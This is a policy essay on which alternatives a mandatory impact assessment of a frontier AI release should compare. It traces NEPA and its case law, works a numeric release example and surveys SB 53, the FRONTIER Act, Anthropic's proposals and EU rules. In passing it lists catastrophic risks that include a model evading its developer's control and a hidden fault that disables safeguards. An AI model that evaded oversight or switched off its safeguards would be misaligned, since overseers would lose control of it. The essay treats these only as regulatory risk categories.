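# Which Alternatives a Mandatory Impact Assessment of a Frontier AI Deployment Must Consider

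## What an alternatives duty is

An alternatives duty is a legal requirement to compare a proposal with other courses of action. It is normally part of an impact assessment, a written study of an activity's likely effects that must be finished before the decision to go ahead. Since 1970, government agencies in the United States have had such a duty when they plan or approve dams, highways, pipelines and oil leases. A legislature can place a similar duty on companies that build AI, but it must then decide which alternatives they have to examine.

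Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Statutes usually define them by the computing power used to train them. An impact assessment usually examines the developer's decision to deploy a model, which means making it available to others. A developer's own use of its model, called internal deployment, can also do harm, and a law may or may not cover it.

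Even an assessment with no section on alternatives contains one comparison, because an effect is a difference between two states of the world. If a developer writes that its model will lead to a certain number of extra computer network break-ins, it is claiming that fewer would happen in some other situation, and the reader needs to know what that situation is. An alternatives duty requires the developer to describe it and to add other options to the comparison, such as a later release, a release to fewer people, or a model built another way.

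### Origins in environmental law

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in December 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. An oil spill off Santa Barbara in early 1969 had angered the public while the bill was being drafted, and residents of many American cities had spent the 1960s protesting against interstate highways that cut through their neighbourhoods. Disputes over a highway are often about where to build it or whether to build it at all, and a list of the chosen route's effects does little to settle either question. More than 100 countries have since enacted environmental policies modelled on NEPA.

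ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, places the core of the act in a single provision. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, a responsible official must write a "detailed statement", now called an environmental impact statement. The original text required the statement to cover five topics: the action's impact, its unavoidable adverse effects, alternatives to it, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. It described the third topic only as "alternatives to the proposed action". A separate paragraph of the act required agencies to study alternatives wherever a proposal involved unresolved conflicts over the use of available resources.

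The federal appeals court in Washington gave an early reading of those words in 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, a case about the licensing of nuclear power plants. The judges took the statement to include environmental costs that the agency might avoid and alternative measures that might "alter the cost-benefit equation". They also thought it should help the agency make its own decision and tell other agencies and the public what the government was about to do. The remark about the equation matters because costs and benefits change with the option, so a favourable balance for one proposal does not show that it is the best one available.

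NEPA also created the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that issued detailed regulations for the agencies in 1978. The older text in the Code of Federal Regulations directed agencies to use the process to find reasonable alternatives that would avoid or minimise a project's adverse effects, and the council called the comparison of alternatives the heart of the impact statement. The council rewrote the regulations in 2020, partly reversed those changes in 2022, rewrote the regulations again in 2024 and withdrew them in 2025, after a federal appeals court had held that NEPA never gave it the power to make binding rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) notes that Congress has since declined to grant it that power, so much of the alternatives duty now depends on the wording of the statute.

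Unlike a likely AI law, NEPA binds federal agencies, and it affects a private company only when the company's project needs a federal permit or federal money. But in 2023 Congress told agencies to set up procedures that let a project's sponsor draft the impact statement under official supervision, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*. A pipeline company that drafts the study of its own pipeline is in much the same position as an AI developer that assesses its own model, because each has expertise in the project and a stake in the result.

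### The clause of 2023, element by element

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, a law mainly about the federal debt ceiling, amended NEPA. Mondaq's *Top 10 Changes In The Debt Ceiling Deal's NEPA Reforms* (2023) describes the amendments as the first in decades. The Act replaced the short 1969 phrase on alternatives with a longer clause. Under the U.S. Code, an agency must now discuss "a reasonable range of alternatives". Each one has to be feasible, both technically and economically, and has to serve the proposal's purpose and need. The discussion must include any negative environmental impacts of not carrying out the proposal.

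In the phrase *a reasonable range*, "range" implies options that differ in some way that matters. Comparing general release of a model with general release at three slightly different prices would not offer a range. "Reasonable" limits the list, since no one can study every possible variant. A reasonable alternative is an option feasible enough, and close enough to the purpose, that the law requires the assessor to study it. Congress gave no number, so courts have had to work out how short a list they will accept.

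*Technical and economic feasibility.* A model that can repair every security flaw in a program but cannot exploit any is not a technically feasible alternative if nobody knows how to build it. An option that would work but would cost more than the whole project could earn is not economically feasible. The clause does not specify whose finances count. A large company may easily afford a safeguard that a small one cannot, so an AI statute that borrowed these words would need to specify whether the test is the particular developer's budget or that of a competent developer in general. Feasibility can also change over time, so a study begun a year before release may rule out a technique that works by the time of release.

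*Purpose and need.* Every impact statement includes a purpose statement, which defines what the proposal is meant to achieve and so rules out options that would not achieve it. Some such filter is hard to avoid, because an agency planning a river crossing learns nothing from studying unrelated projects. But it gives whoever writes the purpose considerable control over which options are considered. For example, many options could meet the purpose "help defenders find security flaws", but almost no options could meet "make this model available to every customer".

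*The harms of not acting.* The wording on the negative impacts of inaction was added in 2023. It addresses a legitimate complaint that a project's opponents can write as though refusal did no harm. If an agency turns down a wind farm, a gas plant may run for longer. The wording covers only the bad effects of inaction, but this is less one-sided than it sounds, because the good effects come from avoiding the project's harms, which the agency has to list anyway. The clause also covers only environmental impacts. An AI law would have to specify which harms of withholding a model belong in the comparison. Attacks that defenders fail to stop without the model surely belong, and delays in finding treatments perhaps do, but the developer's lost revenue is a harder case.

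The sensible reading exempts doing nothing from the purpose test. Read literally, the tests of feasibility and purpose apply to every alternative on the list, including doing nothing. But doing nothing almost never achieves the purpose of the proposed action, so a literal reading would exclude an option that the same sentence requires the agency to analyse.

On paper, the American duty is wider than its best-known clause, because the same section of the U.S. Code contains two other duties to consider alternatives. A drafter who copied only that clause would miss them. One, also from 2023, requires agencies to "study, develop, and describe technically and economically feasible alternatives". It does not mention purpose and need, and it is not limited to actions large enough to require an impact statement. The other applies to proposals that involve unresolved conflicts over resources. It dates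 from the original act, and the 2023 amendments kept it.

The duty has recently become narrower in another respect. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large package meant to speed up energy and infrastructure projects. Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) reports that the new law gives the lead agency control over the purpose, the need and the alternatives, which must align with the goals of the project's sponsor. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026) reports that the bill senators introduced in September had required every alternative *other than no action* to fulfil the purpose and need and to meet the sponsor's goals, which resolved the awkward grammar. The 1969, 2023 and 2026 versions of NEPA would produce rather different lists of alternatives, so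 anyone who proposes NEPA as a model for AI should specify the version.

### No action and the baseline

The no-action alternative is the option of not carrying out the proposal, together with the consequences that would follow. Without those consequences, it is only a decision, which an assessor cannot compare with the proposal. If the proposal is to build a bridge, for example, the no-action alternative might be that the bridge is not built, the ferry keeps running, and traffic on the old bridge upstream grows by a third.

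The baseline is the state of the world against which the assessor measures a proposal's effects. Two common baselines are the world as it is today and a forecast of how it would develop without the proposal. The no-action alternative describes that forecast. An assessor may use it as the baseline but does not have to, although people often treat the two as the same thing. The choice of baseline matters little when conditions change slowly, but it can decide the result in a field that moves as fast as AI. For example, a model that helps amateurs break into networks may add a large risk compared with today, but a small one compared with a forecast in which two other companies release similar models within months. Specialists call the risk measured against the forecast marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists or would exist without it.

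Neither baseline always gives an honest comparison. Today's world is easy to observe, but using it may mean crediting a developer's restraint with preventing harms that would have happened anyway. The forecast is the better comparison in principle, but it depends on guesses about competitors that the developer has strong reason to slant.

### Duties to study and duties to choose

A procedural duty requires studying and explaining the options but does not dictate the choice. NEPA is the standard example. KUNM's *Environmental review bill would sharply restrict public challenges to federal projects* (2025) reports that Richard Glicksman, a professor of environmental law at George Washington University, told a House committee in 2025 that agencies need not follow their own environmental documents and are "free to ignore" them. The 2026 law confirms that reading. Greenberg Traurig describes NEPA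 under that law as an informational procedure that mandates no particular outcome.

A substantive duty forbids a proposal when a better option is available. American law had such a duty before NEPA, in section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act of 1966. Under that section, the Secretary of Transportation may not approve a project that takes land from a public park, a wildlife refuge or a historic site unless he or she finds that there is no "feasible and prudent alternative" and that the plans minimize the damage. If there is a sound route around a park, a highway planner could still choose the route through it under NEPA after publishing the list of routes, but not under section 4(f).

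A procedural duty can still influence decisions. An official who has to write down a better option may choose it, and one who rejects it has to do so publicly, which is roughly what the *Calvert Cliffs* judges had in mind. The duty's influence depends heavily on the remedy for an inadequate study. For decades, a court could hold up a project until the agency had done the work properly. Hunton's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* (2026) explains that the normal remedy under the new law is to send the document back for correction while the permit stays in force and the project continues. The agency must still study the alternatives, but it risks much less if it studies them poorly.

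### What counts as an alternative to releasing a model

Environmental lawyers mostly argue over alternative routes, sites and sizes. For a frontier model, the alternatives fall into three groups, which differ in who controls the option and what kind of evidence is relevant to it.

**Not deploying** is the developer's no-action alternative. It includes partial forms, such as waiting some months or releasing the model only to selected customers. The developer controls all of these options. Assessing them requires evidence about what users would lose, what harm would be avoided, and what anyone would learn in the meantime.

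**Building differently** means achieving the same purpose with another design. The developer might leave certain material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or replace one general system with several narrow ones. The developer also controls these options, but some are available only early on. Changing the training data costs little before training and a great deal afterwards, so if the assessment starts the week before release, many of these options will already fail the feasibility test.

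**Other developers' options** are outside the developer's control but still affect the comparison. Another company may already sell something that serves the purpose with less risk, or may step in if this one holds back, so that users switch to it (known as substitution). Whether a proposer must study things it cannot itself do is an old dispute. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton* (1972), one of the decisions on reasonable alternatives in LSU Law's *Major NEPA Cases*, the Secretary of the Interior had assessed a sale of oil and gas leases off Louisiana, and the judges wanted the assessment to include options controlled by other parts of the government. A private company is less able than a cabinet secretary to predict what others will do.

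### A worked example

Suppose a developer proposes general release of a model with strong cyber skills. The model finds flaws in software, which helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary. The benefits and harms are those to everyone, not just the developer.

The model would bring a benefit of 5 a month for 20 months, until something better replaced it, so the expected benefit is 100. The expected harm is 40 and has two parts. Ordinary misuse, the steady trickle of crimes that the model makes easier, accounts for 10. The other 30 comes from a fault that testing may have missed, such as a way to switch off all the model's safeguards. There is a 10% chance that the fault exists, and it would cause harm of 300 if it did. Not deploying scores zero, because the baseline is a world in which the model stays unreleased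 and nothing else changes.

A proposal passes a net-benefit test if its benefits exceed its harms. General release passes, with a net benefit of 100 − 40 = 60. If the assessment stopped there, the developer could honestly report that release would do much more good than harm.

Another option is a restricted release to vetted security teams. Its benefit is limited to 80, because some people who would have used the model well cannot get it, but its harm is only 8.

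| Option | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deploying | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General release | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Restricted release | 80 | 8 | 72 |

Restriction gives up 20 of benefit and avoids 32 of harm, so its net benefit is 12 higher than that of general release. Even a careful net-benefit calculation for general release alone could not have revealed this. The developer would need a comparative test, which checks whether another available option would do better than the proposal. A procedural duty would require the developer to publish both figures, 72 for restriction and 60 for general release, but would still let it choose general release, which a substantive duty would prohibit.

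The two tests disagree over a wide range of probabilities. If *p* is the chance of the hidden fault, general release scores 90 − 300*p*. It passes the net-benefit test until *p* reaches 30%, where its score falls to zero. But its score drops to 72 when *p* is only 6%. If the restricted release stays at 72, general release passes the net-benefit test and fails the other test whenever *p* is between 6% and 30%. (If part of the restricted release's harm comes from the same fault, the lower end of that range is somewhat below 6%.) Developers seldom know the chance of an undiscovered fault to within a few percentage points.

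This affects how much testing a law can demand. Under the 2023 amendments, an agency need not undertake new scientific research unless it is essential to "a reasoned choice among alternatives" (bill text quoted in Mondaq's *Permitting Reform Hitches A Ride On Debt Ceiling Legislation*, 2023). A costly study might show whether the chance of the fault is 5% or 10%. General release beats the restricted release at 5%, where it scores 75, but loses at 10%, where it scores 60. The study is therefore essential for a comparative test but a waste of money for a net-benefit test, which the proposal passes either way.

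A developer who ignores the comparison will usually seem, afterwards, to have been right. Nine times in ten there is no fault, and general release yields 90, more than the restricted release could yield even if it did no harm. One time in ten the fault is there, and general release yields 100 − 10 − 300 = −210. This is one reason to put the comparison in writing before the release, when nobody knows whether the fault is there.

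All of this depends on the restricted release being among the alternatives compared. If the developer had compared general release only with not deploying, the comparative test would still have been valid, 60 against 0, and the proposal would have passed. The same would happen if the developer defined its goal as general release and the law allowed only alternatives that met that goal.

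## What AI laws and bills now ask about alternatives

Today's frontier-model rules do little to make a developer compare the two releases in that example. The laws and proposals in the first table below require risk assessments, safeguards or published reports, and some let a government stop a dangerous model. None is known to contain a general duty to compare a proposed deployment with other options. Rules for narrower systems, such as benefits software or police cameras, more often include such a duty.

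California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries it out to affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further proposal on 30 November. The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary 2025 code of practice explains how to meet them.

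| Law or proposal | What the developer must produce | What can stop a model | Nearest approach to an alternatives duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | No blocking power; fines for breaches | A description of how the developer decides whether to deploy |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Much the same | No blocking power; fines for breaches | Much the same |
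| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the 2025 Code of Practice | Evaluation and mitigation of systemic risks; under the Code, a report justifying the decision to proceed | The developer's own finding under the Code, or action by the European Commission | A list of possible safeguards that includes staged access |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A framework, a report with each new model and, for the largest developers, outside assessment | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | A description of how the developer decides whether to deploy and whether to use the model internally |
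| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, a safety framework and reports on new models | A court order that the Commerce Department requests | None in published accounts |
| Amodei's proposal | A risk assessment before training or internal deployment | A government finding of unacceptable risk | A waiting period that the law itself would fix |

### California and New York

SB 53 applies its fullest duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively itself. It must also publish a report for each new model, giving the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them and a summary of the risk assessment.

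A company can satisfy the first requirement by explaining that a safety committee reads the test results and approves any model whose risk falls below a stated threshold. This information is useful, and California can fine a company that breaks its own framework. But someone who reads the whole document might still not learn whether the company ever considered a smaller release.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The word "unreasonable" might have made alternatives relevant, since people commonly judge a risk partly by how easily someone could have avoided it. After Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature, amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53.

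### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill uses much of California's structure. A large developer (one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years) would have to publish a framework that covers how it reviews its risk findings to determine "whether to deploy such model" and "whether to internally utilize such model". Separating the two decisions is sensible, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it in its own research. But the framework describes a routine for every model, and the developer need not use it to explain why it chose general release of a particular model over release to vetted customers. The report on each new model is more specific, with entries for intended use, restrictions and the results of risk assessments, but it has no entry for options the developer rejected.

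The bill does contain a test of whether a model is worth its risks, and it is a net-benefit test. Risk mitigation reaches an acceptable level if it ensures that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must arise in certain ways, such as help with a weapon, a crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. (Like SB 53, the bill leaves out some risks from publicly available information.)

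This test is more lenient than the one in the worked example. If only the hidden fault could cause a catastrophe, the 10 units of harm from ordinary misuse don't count, because no single incident is large enough. The benefit of 100 is then weighed against a catastrophic risk of 300*p*, so general release passes until the chance of the fault reaches one in three. The limit was 30% under the full net-benefit test and about 6% under the comparison with restricted release.

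The definition also allows a more useful model to carry more risk, even where an inexpensive safeguard would halve it, because the benefits only have to outweigh the risk. The bill does not explain whose benefits count, or whether to measure them against a world without the model or one in which customers buy a competitor's. A company that counted its own revenue and ignored its competitors could pass the test very easily.

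The bill's later sections come closer to addressing alternatives, but they don't require a comparison either. Under section 5, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would hire a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would report at least every six months and recommend any corrective actions needed to bring mitigation up to the acceptable level. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor another seven to give an opinion on whether it was adequate.

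Corrective actions are a kind of alternative, since each is a different way of building or running the model. But the assessor recommends them only to correct a deficiency, and the net-benefit test determines whether there is one. If general release offered more benefit than catastrophic risk, there would be no deficiency to correct, even if the assessor were convinced that a vetted release would be far better.

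Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce a much wider range of options. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover all uses or only particular people, purposes or channels of access, and it could depend on whether specified safeguards were in place. Such an order could turn a general release into something like the restricted release in the example. The order would have to describe any corrective action that would remove the imminent risk, but the Secretary could act even if no such action existed. The Secretary would have to lift any part of an order that was no longer needed to prevent the imminent risk.

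The bill requires the government to consider partial measures in an emergency, but it places no such duty on a developer planning an ordinary release. Courts might widen that difference, because they could set aside a final order as "arbitrary" or "capricious", a standard that sometimes requires an agency to consider obvious alternatives. In 1983 the Supreme Court faulted the federal highway safety agency for abandoning a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without considering a rule that required airbags alone. A developer could similarly argue that a narrower restriction than the Secretary's would have been enough, but no one could use that review provision to argue that the developer should have chosen a narrower release.

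Section 6 makes the duties cumulative, and section 7 requires a yearly study of the market for assessors. Section 9 would override state requirements on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state law that made developers publish a comparison of release options would probably count as disclosure about catastrophic risk. A law that required the comparison but not its publication might survive, which would be odd, because outsiders could not check the comparison.

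Regulations could still impose a duty to consider alternatives. The bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write minimum requirements for frameworks and for the outside assessments. The frameworks must address the listed topics "at a minimum". The Under Secretary could probably add a comparison of options to either set of requirements, but could also lawfully leave it out.

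### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill sets a threshold of harm instead of weighing benefits. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Politico revealed the draft on 16 October. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and that no other federal agency could suspend it.

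Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would test their models, and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* also lists safety frameworks and transparency reports for new models among the duties. An Anthropic spokesperson says in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* that developers would have to publish their findings. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

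The draft is a legislative version of a policy framework that the company released in June. In it, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have mitigated them, publish the results and answer to an agency with power to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the mandatory tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development. The framework's computing threshold, 10^25 operations according to Quartz (2026), is lower than SB 53's. Baker Botts notes that, to be covered, a developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

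A risk ceiling is easier to apply than a net-benefit test because nobody has to estimate the value of what a general model will do for medicine or education. It also prevents a large promised benefit from excusing a large risk. But a developer whose general release stays under the ceiling has no legal reason to consider releasing the model only to vetted users, even if that would cut the remaining risk by 90%. The requirement that the risk be imminent makes this problem worse, because by then the developer will have lost several of the options it had before training.

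### Amodei's five principles

The proposal in Amodei's essay of 30 November would move the assessment earlier. Companies would complete a risk assessment every time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The assessment would cover safety, alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and security, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. After a defined administrative process, the government could block a release, training run or internal deployment that presented an unacceptable risk.

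The timing could matter more for alternatives than anything else in the proposal, because before training a developer can still choose to build the model differently.

The reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also gives some support for comparing options. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI development is not fixed but depends on choices about training, safeguards and testing, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. If that is right, a study of a single design leaves out much of what determines the risk, and a developer would learn more by comparing several.

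But his principles do not include a duty to compare alternatives. They are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The last two set an alternative in advance. One possible speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve later ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes pacing as a rule under which a model past certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security. With rules like these, no developer has to argue for delay on its own, but the delay is the same whether a model needs a week or a year.

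Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and partly because he thinks the benefits are so large. This is an argument about the no-action alternative, and it includes a forecast of what others would do. A mandatory assessment could require a company to make the same argument for a particular model and supply the evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Anyone who shares that doubt will want the assessment to keep considering the option of not building the model, however many designs the developer compares.

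InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposal calls for a federal minimum that states may exceed, and would keep companies liable for the harm they cause even when they comply. Anthropic's October draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today. A state would therefore be much freer to require developers to publish their alternatives under the November proposal than under the October draft.

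Two other bills in Congress also would not leave the comparison of alternatives to the developer. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make testing by the Department of Energy a condition of deployment. The department would also plan permanent federal oversight, so the options under study would be the government's. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI, which would mean Congress had already chosen the no-action alternative for the systems it covered.

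### The European code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate that risk. The act presumes that a model falls into this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The article does not mention alternatives. A company that signs the more detailed Code of Practice agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error, and to explain that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office.

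The Code also lists examples of safeguards, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access first. These belong to two of the groups of alternatives in the previous section, building differently and partial release. Signatories must put appropriate safeguards in place, but they do not have to explain why they chose one combination over another. The Code makes some use of comparisons with safer models, mainly to determine how much assessment a new model needs.

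This is probably the easiest of the frontier-model regimes to turn into a duty to consider alternatives, because the list of options exists and the developer already has to write a justification. The AI Office would only need to add a heading to the report for the safeguards and forms of access that the developer considered and rejected.

### Rules that do ask

Outside frontier AI, several rules ask directly why someone needs a system at all. Most of them apply to public bodies.

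| Rule | Who answers | What it requires on alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 (EU) | Organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data | An assessment of whether the use is necessary and proportionate |
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment (2023) | Mainly public bodies buying AI | Reasons for preferring AI to an option without algorithms |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments automating decisions | Whether they considered non-automated processes, and what would follow from not deploying |
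| Memorandum M-24-10 (US, 2024; since replaced) | Federal agencies using AI that affects rights or safety | Where they cannot measure the benefit, a showing that AI suits the task better than other strategies |
| Oakland's surveillance ordinance (2018) | City departments | The costs and benefits of each alternative considered, and why each is inadequate |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private users of high-risk AI | Nothing explicit |

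Oakland's requirement to consider alternatives is the strongest. A department that wants a surveillance technology must write a report on its alternatives, including those that involve no new technology. The city council may approve the request only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no alternative with a lower economic cost or less impact on civil liberties would be as effective. The council therefore applies both a net-benefit test and a form of comparative test, and the comparative test makes the duty to consider alternatives substantive.

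The GDPR, Europe's general data protection law, raises a similar question through its test of "necessity". European courts treat a use of personal data as unnecessary if the organisation could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. In a 2019 case about security cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the EU's Court of Justice noted that the owners had first tried an intercom and magnetic card entry system, which had not stopped the crime. That failure helped to show that the cameras were necessary.

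Both tests reject a proposal only if the alternative works *just as well*, a limit that a drafter of AI law could easily overlook. In the worked example, restricted release brings a benefit of 80 and general release brings 100, so neither test would require restricted release, even though it scores better once harm is included. The GDPR can partly make up for this through proportionality, which weighs the gain against the intrusion, and Oakland's council can still refuse a technology whose benefits do not outweigh its costs. But a law that copied only the words "as effective" would almost never require restricted release, since restricting access nearly always loses some good uses.

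The GDPR already applies to some frontier developers, because training data often contains personal information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion that covers developers who rely on their legitimate interests to use such data. The board concluded that using personal data is not necessary if the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. Applying this test means considering a different way to build the model, early enough to affect the design. But the test covers only harm to people through their data, and a model that used no personal data could still cause other harm, such as by helping someone make a weapon.

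Canada's questionnaire has less legal force than Oakland's ordinance but is better designed in one respect. It asks separately whether the department considered a non-automated process and what would happen without the system. A department can answer the first question with a simple yes, but to answer the second it must describe a no-action alternative. The American memorandum was narrower, calling for a comparison with other strategies where an agency could not quantify the benefit. It also directed agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. Its April 2025 replacement, M-25-21, keeps an impact assessment for high-impact uses, which covers the purpose and expected benefit.

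Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but its list of what the assessment must cover surprisingly omits alternatives. The list includes how and how often the organisation will use the system, who may be affected, the specific risks, human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong. An organisation could complete every item for a system that it had no good reason to buy. Where the GDPR also applies, its necessity test fills part of the gap.

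### From buying a tool to selling a model

A public body usually knows what task it needs done before it chooses a tool. A department that processes benefit claims, for example, can compare software with the clerks who do the work now, using records of their speed and errors. The developer of a general model has no single task on which to base such a comparison. Customers may use the same model to write letters, search for new drugs and test networks, and each use has a different non-AI alternative. If asked why AI is preferable to an option without algorithms, the developer could only give an answer so general that it would fit any model.

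The useful comparison for a seller is therefore between the different releases it could make. It can explain why it wants to release this model now, with these abilities and to these users. It knows far more about those options than any customer does, because it has the test results and knows what other designs would cost.

AI companies have worse incentives than city departments, though. A city department that decides against a camera system can spend the money on something else, while a company that decides against releasing a model may lose the return on a very large investment. In Oakland, the police department that wants the technology writes the report, but the city council decides in public. Under SB 53, the same company writes the assessment and decides whether to deploy. The FRONTIER Act would add an outside assessor for the largest companies, but only to check that mitigation was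 adequate.

The effects of a refusal are also harder to predict for a frontier model. If Oakland turns down a camera system, its police will not use that system, and the council can be fairly sure what it has prevented. But people who would have used a withheld model may use another one instead, so a developer would have to forecast the whole market to answer Canada's question about not deploying properly.

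Assessments by buyers are not enough. A hospital or welfare office can decide whether to use a model and which supplier to choose, but it takes the model's training data, its built-in abilities and how widely it is released as given. Thousands of customers could each carefully conclude that the model suited their purposes without anyone examining whether a different model or a narrower release would have served them with less risk to everyone else.

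## How the stated purpose of a model limits the alternatives

In American environmental law, an alternative normally has to serve the proposal's purpose, so disputes over alternatives often become disputes over the purpose statement. Courts have disagreed for decades about how far an applicant's own goals may shape that statement, and three of their decisions differ in ways that matter for AI.

### Toledo, Marion and Eagle Mountain

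In the late 1980s Burlington Air Express flew cargo out of an old wartime hangar in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and wanted a permanent hub. It looked at seventeen sites in four states and chose Toledo Express Airport in Ohio, which the local port authority planned to expand. The expansion needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In its impact statement, the FAA studied only two options in depth, approving the plan and doing nothing, and briefly dismissed the rest, including Fort Wayne. People who lived near the Toledo airport sued.

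Each purpose added to a project can rule out alternatives. In *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the FAA's choice of alternatives, and Judge Clarence Thomas illustrated the effect of purpose with an imaginary nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. If the reactor is meant to supply energy to New England, a reactor across the border in northern New York might do equally well. If it is also meant to create jobs in Vernon, the New York site is a much poorer substitute.

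Thomas let the agency choose its goal, provided that the goal was reasonable. It could not be so narrow that only one option would meet it, which would make the study a formality, or so broad that endless options would. In choosing, the agency should consider what the applicant wanted and, perhaps more importantly, what Congress wanted. Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but had left their location to the market. The FAA had defined its goal as launching a hub in Toledo to help the city's economy, and a hub in Fort Wayne could not meet that goal.

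Judge James Buckley dissented on this point, because he thought the FAA had taken the airline's word that it had no second choice. Burlington's consultants had recommended Toledo as a business judgement, without claiming that it was the only feasible site, and the impact statement did not summarise their confidential report. Burlington admitted it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne, where a main obstacle was money. Fort Wayne was still trying to put together an offer in April 1990, weeks before the FAA published its final statement. Buckley thought the agency should treat self-serving statements from a project's main beneficiary with "a degree of skepticism", though he did not accuse the airline of lying. The FAA could not order Burlington to stay in Fort Wayne, but it could refuse to approve Toledo, and the impact statement was supposed to inform that decision.

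Buckley also argued that the purpose had distorted the no-action alternative. The FAA reported that without the project Toledo would forgo 750 jobs and $17 million in the first full year. It did not subtract the jobs that would then remain in Fort Wayne or go to another city. The majority replied that counting those jobs would bring back the options that the purpose had excluded, this time through the section on doing nothing. Buckley seems to be right, since the consequences of doing nothing include whatever the applicant does next. An AI developer could make the FAA's mistake by counting everyone who would lose access to a withheld model and ignoring what they would use instead.

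Six years later, in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, agreed with Buckley's dissent and quoted it. The city of Marion wanted to dam a creek and use the new lake to supply both itself and a rural water district. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve a permit, studied only options that would supply both customers from a single source. The court held that this purpose was too narrow because nobody had shown that Marion and the district needed to get their water from the same place. Marion's treatment plant was twelve miles from the proposed lake but only seven from an existing pipeline that carried water from another lake.

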